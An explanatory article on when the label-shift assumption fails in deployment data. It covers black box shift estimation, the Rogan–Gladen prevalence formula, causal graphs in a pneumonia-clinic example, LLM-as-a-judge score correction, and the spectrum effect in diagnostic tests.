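# When the label-shift assumption fails in deployment data, and how to tell

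## What label shift assumes and what it is used for

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "disease" or "no disease" for a chest X-ray, or "fraud" or "legitimate" for a card payment. Its developers train it and measure its errors on source data, which are cases whose true classes they know. Once in use, it receives deployment data, which usually come without labels and often from a later time or another place. Label shift is the assumption that only the class frequencies have changed, and that the cases within each class look as they did in the source data.

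If the assumption is true, the classifier's outputs on deployment data and its error rates on the source data are enough to work out how common each class now is, without labeling any new cases. A hospital could track the prevalence of a disease from week to week this way. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) note in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that the task is impossible without some assumption of this kind, since the relation between inputs and classes could have changed in any way.

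### Two ways to split the same distribution

Write x for the input (the image, the symptoms, the text) and y for the true class. Let p stand for probabilities in the source data and q for probabilities in the deployment data. The class prior p(y) is the share of cases that belong to class y. For a disease, it is the prevalence among the people the classifier sees, which may differ from the prevalence in the population at large. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) describes the inputs among cases of one class: which X-ray images ill people produce, and how often each kind turns up. The joint distribution of inputs and classes then splits in two equivalent ways:

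p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

For a single population the choice between them is a matter of convenience. It starts to matter when the population changes, because each line offers a different factor to hold fixed. Label shift fixes the class-conditional distributions and lets the priors move. Covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable) fixes the probability of each class given the input and lets the inputs move:

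Label shift: q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y)

Covariate shift: q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x)

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists eight names for label shift, including prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change.

Covariate shift and label shift can imply very different probabilities for the same patient. Suppose half the people in the source data were ill, one in ten is ill at deployment, and a well-calibrated classifier gives some patient an 80% chance of illness. That figure is still correct under covariate shift, but under label shift it has to be adjusted by the importance weight of each class, the ratio q(y)/p(y). The weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for illness and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for health. Following Bayes' rule, we multiply each probability by its weight, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for illness and 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36 for health. We then rescale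 so that the two sum to 1, and the patient's chance of being ill is 0.16/0.52, or about 31%.

Whether label shift or covariate shift suits a problem depends partly on the direction of cause and effect. Lipton and colleagues, following Schölkopf and others, connect label shift with anticausal prediction, or predicting a cause from its effects, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. An outbreak can make a disease more common without changing the symptoms it causes. Covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes. *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) gives the example of estimating opinions, where the training data may come from a different part of the population than the one a pollster wants to measure.

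This is a rule of thumb. When an unobserved variable affects both the input and the class, neither assumption is true, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge, although label shift may still be a fair approximation. Descriptions of label shift also tend to include cases where the assumption may be false. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) motivates label shift with medical diagnoses, trending topics on social media, and fraud detectors that must adapt to changing patterns of fraud. The fraud example is doubtful because label shift covers an increase in the share of fraud cases, but if fraudsters change their methods, the inputs within the class "fraud" change and the assumption is false.

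### From prediction rates to class priors

The obvious way to estimate prevalence is to count how many cases the classifier assigns to each class. That count inherits the classifier's errors. To remove them, one needs the confusion matrix, the table of how often cases of each true class receive each predicted class. Take a disease classifier with these rates in the source data:

| | Truly ill | Truly well |
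|---|---|---|
| Flagged as ill | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Not flagged | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Each column describes one true class and sums to one. The classifier's sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, is 0.90. Its specificity, the share of well people it leaves unflagged, is 0.95, so its false positive rate is 0.05. These numbers don't depend on how many ill people the source data contained.

Lipton and colleagues call their method black box shift estimation (BBSE), because it needs only the classifier's outputs and no access to its inner workings. The derivation is short. Let ŷ = f(x) be the predicted class, where f is the classifier and stays the same throughout. The true class can influence the prediction only by way of the input. So if the inputs within class y keep their distribution, the predictions within class y keep theirs:

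q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y)

This is the only place where label shift enters, and everything afterwards rests on it. In words, the confusion matrix from the source data is still correct at deployment. The overall rate of each prediction at deployment is then an average over the true classes, with the unknown priors as weights:

q(ŷ) = Σ q(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y), summing over all classes y

With k classes there are k such equations, one for each predicted class, and k unknown priors. If m is the vector of prediction rates, π the vector of priors and C the confusion matrix, the system is m = Cπ. Counting predictions on unlabeled deployment data gives m, and the labeled source data give C. If C has an inverse, the priors are π = C⁻¹m.

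Solving the system with joint rates p(ŷ, y) in C, instead of conditional ones, directly gives the importance weight q(y)/p(y) for each class. Developers can then retrain the classifier with each source case weighted according to its class.

Besides label shift itself, BBSE needs two conditions. First, every class present at deployment must occur in the source data. A disease that appeared after the source data were complete has no column in the matrix C, so the calculation will distribute its patients among the old classes. Second, the classifier must separate the classes well enough for C to be invertible. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy, and a biased or badly calibrated classifier can meet it. This condition fails when, for example, a three-class model predicts influenza and the common cold at identical rates for patients with either. Two columns of C are then the same, and any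 division of the infections between the two diseases fits the prediction rates equally well. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging such classes or using the classifier's probabilities instead of its final choices.

Using probabilities helps only if the inputs contain enough information to distinguish the classes. In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Lecestre (2026) treats the deployment data as a mixture of fixed class-conditional distributions and requires these to be linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Without that, different priors can produce exactly the same input distribution, so the priors are not identifiable and no method could recover them, even from unlimited data. Developers can at least check whether the confusion matrix is invertible on the source data before deployment.

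### The two-class formula

With two classes the system reduces to one line. The people whom the classifier flags are a mixture of ill people it catches and well people it flags by mistake:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for the prevalence gives

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose the classifier in the table flags 13.5% of deployment cases. Then the prevalence is (0.135 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.085/0.85 = 0.10. Among 1,000 people, 100 would be ill and 900 well. The classifier would flag 90 of the ill and 45 of the well, for a total of 135, which matches the observed 13.5%. Using the flagged share as the prevalence would overstate it by more than a third. If the prevalence doubles to 20%, the classifier flags 22%, and the same formula, with the same two error rates, gives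 20%. For this classifier, the flagged share is too high when the true prevalence is below one third and too low when it is above.

Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator because Rogan and Gladen set it out in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Machine-learning researchers who work on quantification, the estimation of class frequencies, call it adjusted classify and count. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African health study, of whom 12, or 5.3%, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study of a rapid test common in the region had found a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969. Correcting for those rates lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%.

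The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. The formula also divides by the difference between sensitivity and false positive rate, so errors grow as the two rates get closer. When they are far apart, as in the table, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged becomes an error of about 1.2 points in the prevalence. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.50, it becomes ten points, and when the two rates are equal the formula divides by zero. These are sampling problems, which more data or a better classifier will reduce.

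The main alternative to BBSE adjusts the classifier's probabilities and the estimated priors in turn until they agree, which amounts to finding the priors that make the deployment data most likely. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, report that this maximum-likelihood approach usually outperforms BBSE in experiments. Its guarantees require a calibrated classifier as well as an invertible confusion matrix. It also assumes label shift, so switching to it from BBSE gives no protection when that assumption is false.

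### What rides on the assumption

Estimates of prevalence usually inform decisions, because prevalence affects how likely a flagged person is to be ill. At 10% prevalence, 90 of the 135 people flagged in the example are ill, or two in three. At 1% prevalence, the same classifier would flag about 58 people in 1,000, of whom 9 are ill, fewer than one in six. A clinic that follows up every flag at 10% prevalence might reasonably want a stricter threshold at 1%. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), which covers 30 medical classification tasks, reports that ignoring a change in prevalence can severely damage calibration, the choice of decision threshold and the assessment of performance. It proposes estimating the deployment prevalence from the data and adjusting the trained classifier to it, again without new labels. An error in the estimate would then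 affect the decisions.

The same arithmetic is now used outside medicine, to evaluate large language models. Developers often have one model judge whether another's answers are correct, and the judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply the two-class formula to these scores, taking the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample graded by people. They show that the corrected score remains unbiased when the graded sample and the test set have different distributions. This holds if the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, which label shift would guarantee.

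*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when a judge's error rates depend on more than whether an answer is right. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model's answers and 1.09 for another's, where 1.00 means the judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Using one shared set of error rates to compare models on biology produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

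Nothing in the formula reveals such a failure. It takes one number from the deployment data, the share flagged, and two from the source data. If the sensitivity at deployment has dropped, the calculation still subtracts 0.05 and divides by 0.85. With the classifier in the table, any flagged share between 5% and 90% yields a prevalence between 0 and 100%, so an estimate can be possible and still be wrong enough to mislead. Only a share outside that range gives an impossible result, which Edwards and colleagues read as a possible sign that the validation data do not apply to the population under study.

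Confidence intervals do not account for violations of the label-shift assumption either. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a language model's error rates on 164 labeled pairs of items to correct its judgments on 65,704 pairs. The intervals allow for chance variation in those rates but not for a difference in the rates between the small set and the large one, and the paper lists its assumption of constant sensitivity and specificity as a limitation. Collecting more unlabeled cases would only narrow the interval around whatever value the rates from the small set imply. González and colleagues consider unchanged class-conditional distributions hard to achieve or verify in practice. They simulated several kinds of shift and found no existing method robust to all of them.

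How much to trust an estimate therefore depends on the conditions where the classifier is used. Which changes in patients, testing policy or equipment alter the inputs within a class, and which alter only the priors? When inputs within a class change, how wrong does the estimated prevalence become, and would the unlabeled data look any different? Can a weaker assumption replace label shift? When only new labels can settle the question, how many are needed?

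## A pneumonia outbreak: when inputs within a class stay the same

Lipton and colleagues introduce label shift with an imagined clinic. In August, its developers train a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays from the previous year, when 0.1% of patients had the disease. For several months the classifier flags about 0.1% of new patients, but in one week of January it flags 5%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the patients or their X-rays must have. The problem is to estimate how common pneumonia is now.

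The example doesn't give error rates, so suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.04%, which together produce the 0.1% flagged in a normal month. Under label shift, the two-class formula then puts the prevalence in January at (0.05 − 0.0004)/(0.60 − 0.0004), or about 8.3%. Lipton and colleagues also suspect a figure above 5%. A classifier trained on data in which pneumonia was very rare will call most doubtful images healthy, and in an outbreak many of those patients are ill.

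A suspicious X-ray should be more likely to mean pneumonia during a January outbreak than in August, but covariate shift assumes it is equally likely in both months. Lipton and colleagues consider a case where cough is the only input. If 80% of people with pneumonia cough, and 10% of everyone else does, then raising the prevalence from 0.1% to 8.3% raises the share of coughing patients who have pneumonia from less than 1% to 42%.

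### Why an outbreak can leave the images alone

The link between label shift and anticausal prediction rests on a more general argument. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) separate the distribution of a cause from the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. They assume that neither contains information about the other, so if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change too. In the clinic, where the disease causes the image, an outbreak changes p(y) but not the mechanism p(x|y), which determines what infected lungs look like on an X-ray.

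Their own example is handwriting. Someone intends to write a 7, and that intention produces a hand movement and then an image. If people start writing more 7s, the 7s still look the same.

This argument describes what to expect by default. The paper proves no theorems, and it assumes that no unobserved variable affects both cause and effect. It also allows for the mechanism to change, and an outbreak could change both factors at once. Viral pneumonia often appears as diffuse shadowing in both lungs, and bacterial pneumonia as a dense patch in one part of a lung. If a virus causes the January outbreak and most of last year's cases were bacterial, the typical image in the class "pneumonia" will differ from last year's. A change in case severity would have a similar effect.

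Whether a prediction task is anticausal also depends on what the label records. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. If the label is instead a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" based on the photograph, the edit would change it, so the image causes the label.

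The pneumonia example passes this test less clearly than it seems to, because its labels record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. Say the physician goes by the X-ray alone, recognizes 90% of true cases and wrongly diagnoses one healthy patient in 1,000. Among 100,000 patients in a normal month, 90 of the 100 ill people receive the diagnosis and so do about 100 healthy ones, who make up more than half of the "diagnosed" class. In January, with 8,300 people ill, healthy patients make up only about 1% of the class. The images in the class have therefore changed, even though pneumonia looks the same and the physician reads X-rays the same way. Label shift still holds for the disease, but for the diagnosis covariate shift holds instead, unless news of the outbreak makes the physician quicker to diagnose. Castro and colleagues note that real labels are often mixed cases, since a radiologist's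 report may also draw on blood tests.

### Which arrows break the assumption

Let s stand for the setting a case comes from, either source or deployment. Label shift is then a statement of conditional independence:

x ⊥ s | y, which means P(x | y, s = source) = P(x | y, s = deployment)

This means that once we know a patient's true class, knowing which setting the X-ray came from doesn't help us predict what the image will look like. A causal graph helps us check whether this assumption is plausible. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the probabilities of the second, with everything else held constant. An arrow from s marks a difference between the two settings. In the table, u is chronic lung disease, which the clinic has not recorded.

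| Causal graph | What happened | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| s → y → x | An outbreak made pneumonia more common | Holds |
| s → y → x, and s → x | An outbreak, and the clinic bought a new scanner | Fails |
| s → u → y → x, and u → x | More patients now have chronic lung disease, which raises the risk of pneumonia and also shows on X-rays | Fails |
| s → y → x, and y ← u → x | An outbreak, in a clinic where the share of patients with chronic lung disease is unchanged | Fails in general |

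In the first graph, the setting affects the image only through the disease, so it has no effect once the disease is fixed. In the other graphs, a second path still connects the setting to the image. How much the images differ depends on how strong the effects along that path are, and a new scanner may matter very little.

Even in an anticausal task, the setting can directly affect the image, which adds an arrow from s to x. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier of skin conditions trained on photographs from a teledermatology service in two US states. They compared its source data with 1,843 labeled cases from Colombia and found a significant difference in the images, even after accounting for age, sex and the condition itself. Part of the difference was in the number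 of photographs per case. For older women with one type of benign growth, the median was three in the US data and five in the Colombian data. The classifier combines all the photographs of a case, so its input had changed. That comparison covers only 61 and 18 cases, but it shows how an office's habits can directly affect a classifier's input.

In the third graph, only the patient's health directly affects the image. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) analyzes two hospitals whose patients belong to the same unrecorded subgroups in different proportions. Within each subgroup, inputs and disease are related in the same way at both hospitals, but the label-shift and covariate-shift assumptions both fail for the patients as a whole. The correct adjustment weights each subgroup by q(u)/p(u). A label-shift adjustment weights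 each class by q(y)/p(y), which causes an error that does not shrink with more data. The paper's remedy requires richer source data, including a stand-in for the subgroup (the region where a patient lives might stand in for income) and intermediate findings such as a physician's summary of an infection.

The last graph is easy to overlook because the outbreak acts only on the disease and the mix of patients stays constant. Suppose 10% of patients have chronic lung disease. Their risk of pneumonia is normally 0.55%, against 0.05% for everyone else, which gives the overall 0.1%. People with chronic lung disease account for 55% of pneumonia cases. If the outbreak adds eight percentage points to everybody's risk, that share falls to 11%, and the typical X-ray of a pneumonia patient now shows otherwise healthy lungs. If the outbreak instead multiplies everybody's risk by 80, people with chronic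 lung disease still account for 55% of cases, but their share of the patients without pneumonia falls from 10% to 6%. Label shift may therefore be nearly right for one class and quite wrong for another when there is a hidden common cause, depending on which patients the outbreak affects.

### When some of the inputs are causes

Besides symptoms and images, most medical classifiers that use patient records take inputs such as age, occupation and smoking, which come before the disease and may contribute to it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) studies prediction from such a mixture of cause and effect features, and points out that familiar assumptions like covariate shift already contain causal claims.

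Suppose a disease affects 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers. Smoking then falls from 20% of the population to 10%, and nothing else changes.

| | Source | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers in the population | 20% | 10% |
| Prevalence of the disease | 2.0% + 0.8% = 2.8% | 1.0% + 0.9% = 1.9% |
| Smokers among the sick | 2.0/2.8 = 71% | 1.0/1.9 = 53% |
| Smokers among the well | 18.0/97.2 = 19% | 9.0/98.1 = 9% |

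Label shift requires the last two rows to stay the same, and both have changed. Covariate shift holds exactly, because the risk at each level of smoking has not changed.

A crude classifier that flags every smoker illustrates the effect on the estimate. In the source data, it has a sensitivity of 71% and a false positive rate of 19%. At deployment it flags 10% of people, and the two-class formula returns a prevalence of −16%, which is visibly wrong because prevalence can't be negative. If smoking had risen to 30% instead, the true prevalence would be 3.7% and the formula would return 22%. That is a possible prevalence, so the error would not be obvious from the estimate alone.

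Adding symptoms or an X-ray to the input doesn't fix this. Label shift requires every part of the input to keep the same distribution within each class, and the distribution of smoking changes. So one feature that causes pneumonia is enough to break the assumption for the full input, even if all the other features are effects of the disease. A classifier that gives smoking little weight may still be only slightly affected.

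The developers could remove smoking from the inputs and keep only the effects of the disease. This works if smoking influences the remaining inputs only through the disease. It probably doesn't work for a chest X-ray, since smoking also damages the lungs of people who never develop the disease. Smoking would then be an unrecorded cause of both the disease and the image, like chronic lung disease in the clinic.

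### From rebalanced data to weather forecasts

In one situation, label shift needs no causal argument. Suppose a developer has a large collection of labeled X-rays and draws 500 at random from those with pneumonia and 500 from those without. The new dataset has a prevalence of 50%, whatever the prevalence in the collection, and each class is a random sample of the same class in the collection. Label shift between the two therefore holds by construction, and would even if the labels were meaningless. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, make the same observation about reweighting a dataset by class.

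Developers often train image classifiers on equal numbers of every class and then use them where some classes are rare. Researchers also create label shift by changing the class proportions to test their methods. Lipton and colleagues resampled collections of handwritten digits and small photographs by class, so their experiments show how well BBSE works when its assumption is true, not whether a hospital in January meets that assumption.

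The guarantee depends on drawing both classes from the population in which the classifier will be used. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease found mostly in older men. The company could easily get blood from patients but not from healthy older men, so it used university students as its healthy group. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and other differences unrelated to the disease. In real use, the healthy people tested would also be older men. Their blood would differ from the students', so a false positive rate measured on students would be a poor estimate of the rate among these men. Any change in who gets tested raises the same concern.

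In weather forecasting, by contrast, the input (today's atmospheric conditions) causes the class (whether it rains tomorrow). Flores and colleagues call label shift in this setting "incoherent". That is a little strong, since one can still compare the conditions that precede rain in two periods and might find them alike. Label shift and covariate shift can even hold together when the input determines the class with certainty, as *Dive into Deep Learning* notes. But no mechanism would keep p(x|y) fixed as the climate or the season changes. Weather has the same structure as the smoking example. If low pressure becomes more common, rain does too, and the mix of conditions before rainy days changes.

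Predicting hospital readmission belongs between these cases. A readmission next month cannot cause today's blood results, so the direct anticausal argument does not apply, and Flores and colleagues group many "time until something happens" outcomes with the weather. But some inputs are effects of an illness that also leads to readmission. For example, heart failure can cause fluid in the lungs and later bring the patient back. If the class were "heart failure", label shift might be a sensible starting point for such signs. When the class is readmission, the illness is a common cause of these inputs and the outcome, while other inputs, such as age and living conditions, are causes of the outcome. A change in hospital policy can also violate both assumptions. If a hospital opens more beds and readmits milder cases, its readmitted patients are healthier than before, which violates label shift,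 and a given patient is more likely to be readmitted, which violates covariate shift.

Schrouff and colleagues give a real example with a similar outcome, a stay of more than three days in intensive care. They trained a model on 17,641 patients from general units and applied it to 10,442 from cardiac units. Age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments differed between the two groups. The reason for admission, which was not an input to the model, influences nearly everything in the record and determines which unit a patient enters.

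For outcomes like these, some researchers keep the causes and discard the effects, the opposite of what the label-shift assumption implies. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) does this to keep predictions stable when the patients change. But in its tests, a version that also used non-causal variables performed even better. Neither selection rule is safe to use without considering what has changed.

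### What to ask before looking at the data

People who know how a clinic works can answer much of this without a single deployment case. Castro and colleagues recommend reconstructing how the data came about and drawing the full causal diagram, including the places where the settings differ. For label shift, the useful questions are these:

- Where does the label come from? Would editing the input have changed it? A laboratory result and a radiologist's opinion can differ on this even when they nearly always agree.
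- Which inputs could have contributed to the disease, and have any of them become more or less common?
- What is different now, and what does it act on? A season of infections acts on the disease, a scanner acts on the image, and a new strain may act on the frequency of the disease and on its appearance.
- Does anything unrecorded affect both the disease and the input? If so, has it become more common, or has the risk increased more for some people than for others?
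- How did people in each class get into the source data, and do patients reach the classifier in the same way today?

The answers will often be incomplete. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) notes that in practice one can sometimes identify only a few arrows of the graph and part of what has shifted. Several things may also have changed together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* applies Castro and colleagues' types of shift to three sources of mammograms. Masses were malignant in 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. Age affects both the risk of breast cancer and the density of the breast tissue in the image. So although a tumor does cause the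 appearance of the mass, the difference in prevalence came with a difference in age, and assuming label shift between these sites would require further evidence.

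## A diagnostic test moved from hospital to primary care: changes in disease severity

Hospital patients are usually sicker than patients in general practice, because many mild cases never reach a hospital. If a test is evaluated in a hospital and then used in general practice, the disease will be both less common and milder there. The two-class formula corrects for the lower prevalence but not for the milder disease. The class "ill" now includes a larger share of mild cases, even though the test is the same and the disease still causes the symptoms.

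Medical researchers call the resulting variation in sensitivity and specificity the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) traces the idea to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed in 1978 that clinical studies can misrepresent how a test performs in practice if they include too narrow a range of people with or without the disease. Many authors still write "spectrum bias", although a sensitivity measured in a hospital can be correct for that hospital. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "effect", as Mulherin and Miller did in 2002, because the variation is inherent in testing different groups of patients.

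### Sensitivity as an average

Suppose a disease is either severe or mild, and a test detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If 70% of a hospital's ill patients have the severe form, then

sensitivity = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 84.5%

In a general practice where only 30% have the severe form, it is

sensitivity = 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 70.5%

The test is as good as before at detecting a severe case, and as good as before at detecting a mild one. Only the case mix has changed, meaning the proportions in which severities occur among the ill. The same averaging applies to the inputs themselves. With s for severity,

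p(x | ill) = Σ p(s | ill) p(x | s), summing over all severities s

Moving the test changes the mix of severities among ill patients, p(s | ill), but does not change p(x | s), the distribution of x at each severity. The label-shift assumption therefore holds if severe and mild disease are treated as separate classes, but fails if they are combined into one.

The failure does not harm a prevalence estimate if the test detects all severities equally well, because its average sensitivity then doesn't depend on the mix of severities. Label shift would still be false, since the inputs within the class would have changed, but the confusion matrix would stay correct, which is all BBSE requires.

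People without the disease are a mixture too, because some are healthy and others have a condition that resembles it. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood that helps doctors diagnose heart failure but may also be raised in kidney failure and in high blood pressure of the lungs. The test's specificity is an average over these groups, weighted by each group's share of the people without heart failure. Kidney failure is probably more common on a hospital ward than in a general practice, so the test would give more false alarms on the ward.

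Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, measured such differences for the cervical smear test in 1,781 women. All of the women also had a colposcopy (a magnified inspection of the cervix), followed by a biopsy if it showed anything abnormal. Some had come for routine screening, and the others were at a referral clinic because an earlier smear had been abnormal.

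| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Prevalence of precancerous changes or cancer | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity, normal reading | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity, normal reading | 94% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, blind reading | 75% | 89% |
| Specificity, blind reading | 92% | 77% |

In the normal reading, the pathologist knew the woman's history. In the blind reading, two pathologists who didn't know it examined each smear separately and then settled any disagreement. The gap in specificity between the settings was 34 percentage points in the normal reading and 15 in the blind one, so part of the original gap probably came from the readers' expectations rather than differences in the cells. The blind reading is the better guide to how error rates might change for software that receives only the image, because the patient's history can't influence its output.

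Elie and Coste reserve the term "spectrum bias" for differences that also alter the likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio for a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and it determines how much the result should raise a doctor's estimate that the patient is ill. Their distinction makes sense for diagnosing individuals, but it is too lenient for estimating prevalence. If the sensitivity falls from 90% to 72% and the false positive rate from 5% to 4%, the likelihood ratio for a positive result stays at 18, and at 10% prevalence two in three people who test positive are still ill. But the test now flags 10.8% of people instead of 13.5%, so the two-class formula with the old rates gives a prevalence of 6.8% instead of 10%.

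### Disease as a cut-off on a scale

Many diseases lie on a continuous scale from well to mild to severe. Doctors diagnose diabetes, for instance, when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a disease of this kind. Each person has a true value X, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and has the disease if X is at least 7. The test gives a measurement Z, which is X with some error. The researchers then shifted the average of X and kept the disease threshold at 7.

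As prevalence fell, sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Each varied by about 30 percentage points over the simulated range, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

A measurement error changes the result only for people close to the threshold. If the average of X is exactly at the threshold, half the population is ill, and 38% of the ill are within half a standard deviation of it. If the average is two standard deviations below the threshold, only 2.3% of people are ill, but 73% of them are that close. Among the well, the share that close falls from 38% to less than 5%. So a fall in the average makes the disease rarer, the typical case milder and the typical well person healthier.

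Like chronic lung disease in the causal graphs for the pneumonia clinic, X affects both the label and the test result, and its distribution has changed. Label shift would fail even if the measurement were perfect, because glucose values among people with diabetes would still differ between the hospital and primary care, though a perfect measurement would classify everyone correctly.

Prevalence alone doesn't determine the error rates, however. In a second simulation, Usher-Smith and colleagues gave X two separate peaks, one for the well and one for the ill, with few people in between. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the population with a single peak. Two separate peaks could arise in a study that recruits its patients in a hospital and its healthy participants in the community.

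They illustrate the consequences with a hypothetical general practitioner considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. About 10% of these patients have such an infection. One report on the test compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. If those rates applied in the practice, a positive result would mean a 78% chance of infection. Another report, from the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would lower that chance to 50%.

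If the practice estimated prevalence instead, the error would be much smaller. With the general-population rates, the test flags 14.4% of patients. Applying the two-class formula with the hospital rates then gives an estimated prevalence of 12%, fairly close to the true 10%, because the missed infections and extra false alarms nearly cancel. A reasonable prevalence estimate is therefore no evidence that the error rates are right, or that it is safe to prescribe antibiotics based on them.

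### How stable are sensitivity and specificity in practice?

Textbooks often treat both rates as fixed properties of a test. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* attributes this view to Ledley and Lusted, who thought the rates depend on the nature of the disease and not on the population. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, advised readers to consider the rates stable "for all intents and purposes". Their example is a blood test for prostate cancer that detected 489 (98%) of the 499 cancers among 2,162 men. They would expect the test to detect 98% of cancers in another town too, whether 10 men there had cancer or 1,000. They mention in parentheses that population factors can make the rates vary, but don't discuss this because they consider it an advanced topic.

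Their reasoning is correct if the label-shift assumption holds, which here means that the cancers in the other town are about as advanced as those in the original study and the men without cancer have similar test results. The assumption would probably fail if the other town tested all its older men, because every man in the original study had a moderately raised result on a related blood test and had gone on to have a biopsy.

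Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that looked for a link between prevalence and accuracy in 23 meta-analyses. Eight of them showed a statistically significant link. Specificity fell by an average of 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Some of the differences were large. Among studies of CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% at a prevalence of 25% to 98% at a prevalence of 82%, and specificity fell from 97% to 58%.

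*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covers 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, it compares the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. In the high-prevalence studies, the odds that the test detected an ill person were 1.47 times as high, and the odds that it cleared a well person were 0.47 times as high. With these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity at high prevalence. Both changes are in the same direction as in the single-peak simulation.

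Murad and colleagues suggest that prevalence is a proxy for severity, since specialist clinics see more cases and sicker ones. Studies may also have used different cut-offs, or imperfect reference tests whose errors matter more at some prevalences than at others. Only 14 of the 92 systematic reviews that supplied the data discussed the spectrum effect, so Murad and colleagues could not explore how much of the association it explains.

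The textbook view fits some tests well. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay*, pooled 22 studies of a genetic test for the toxin-producing form of a gut bacterium. Where prevalence was below 15%, sensitivity was 99% and specificity 96%. Where prevalence was higher, they were 97% and 95%. The test's target is nearly yes-or-no, because a stool sample either contains the toxin gene or doesn't, and the test can detect very small amounts of it. Even so, results varied between studies more than chance would explain.

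Disease severity can still affect genetic tests, though. *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African study of a genetic test that uses tongue swabs, in people who had tuberculosis without symptoms. The test was positive for everyone with a high or medium amount of bacteria in their sputum (mucus from the lungs), but for only 19% of those with less.

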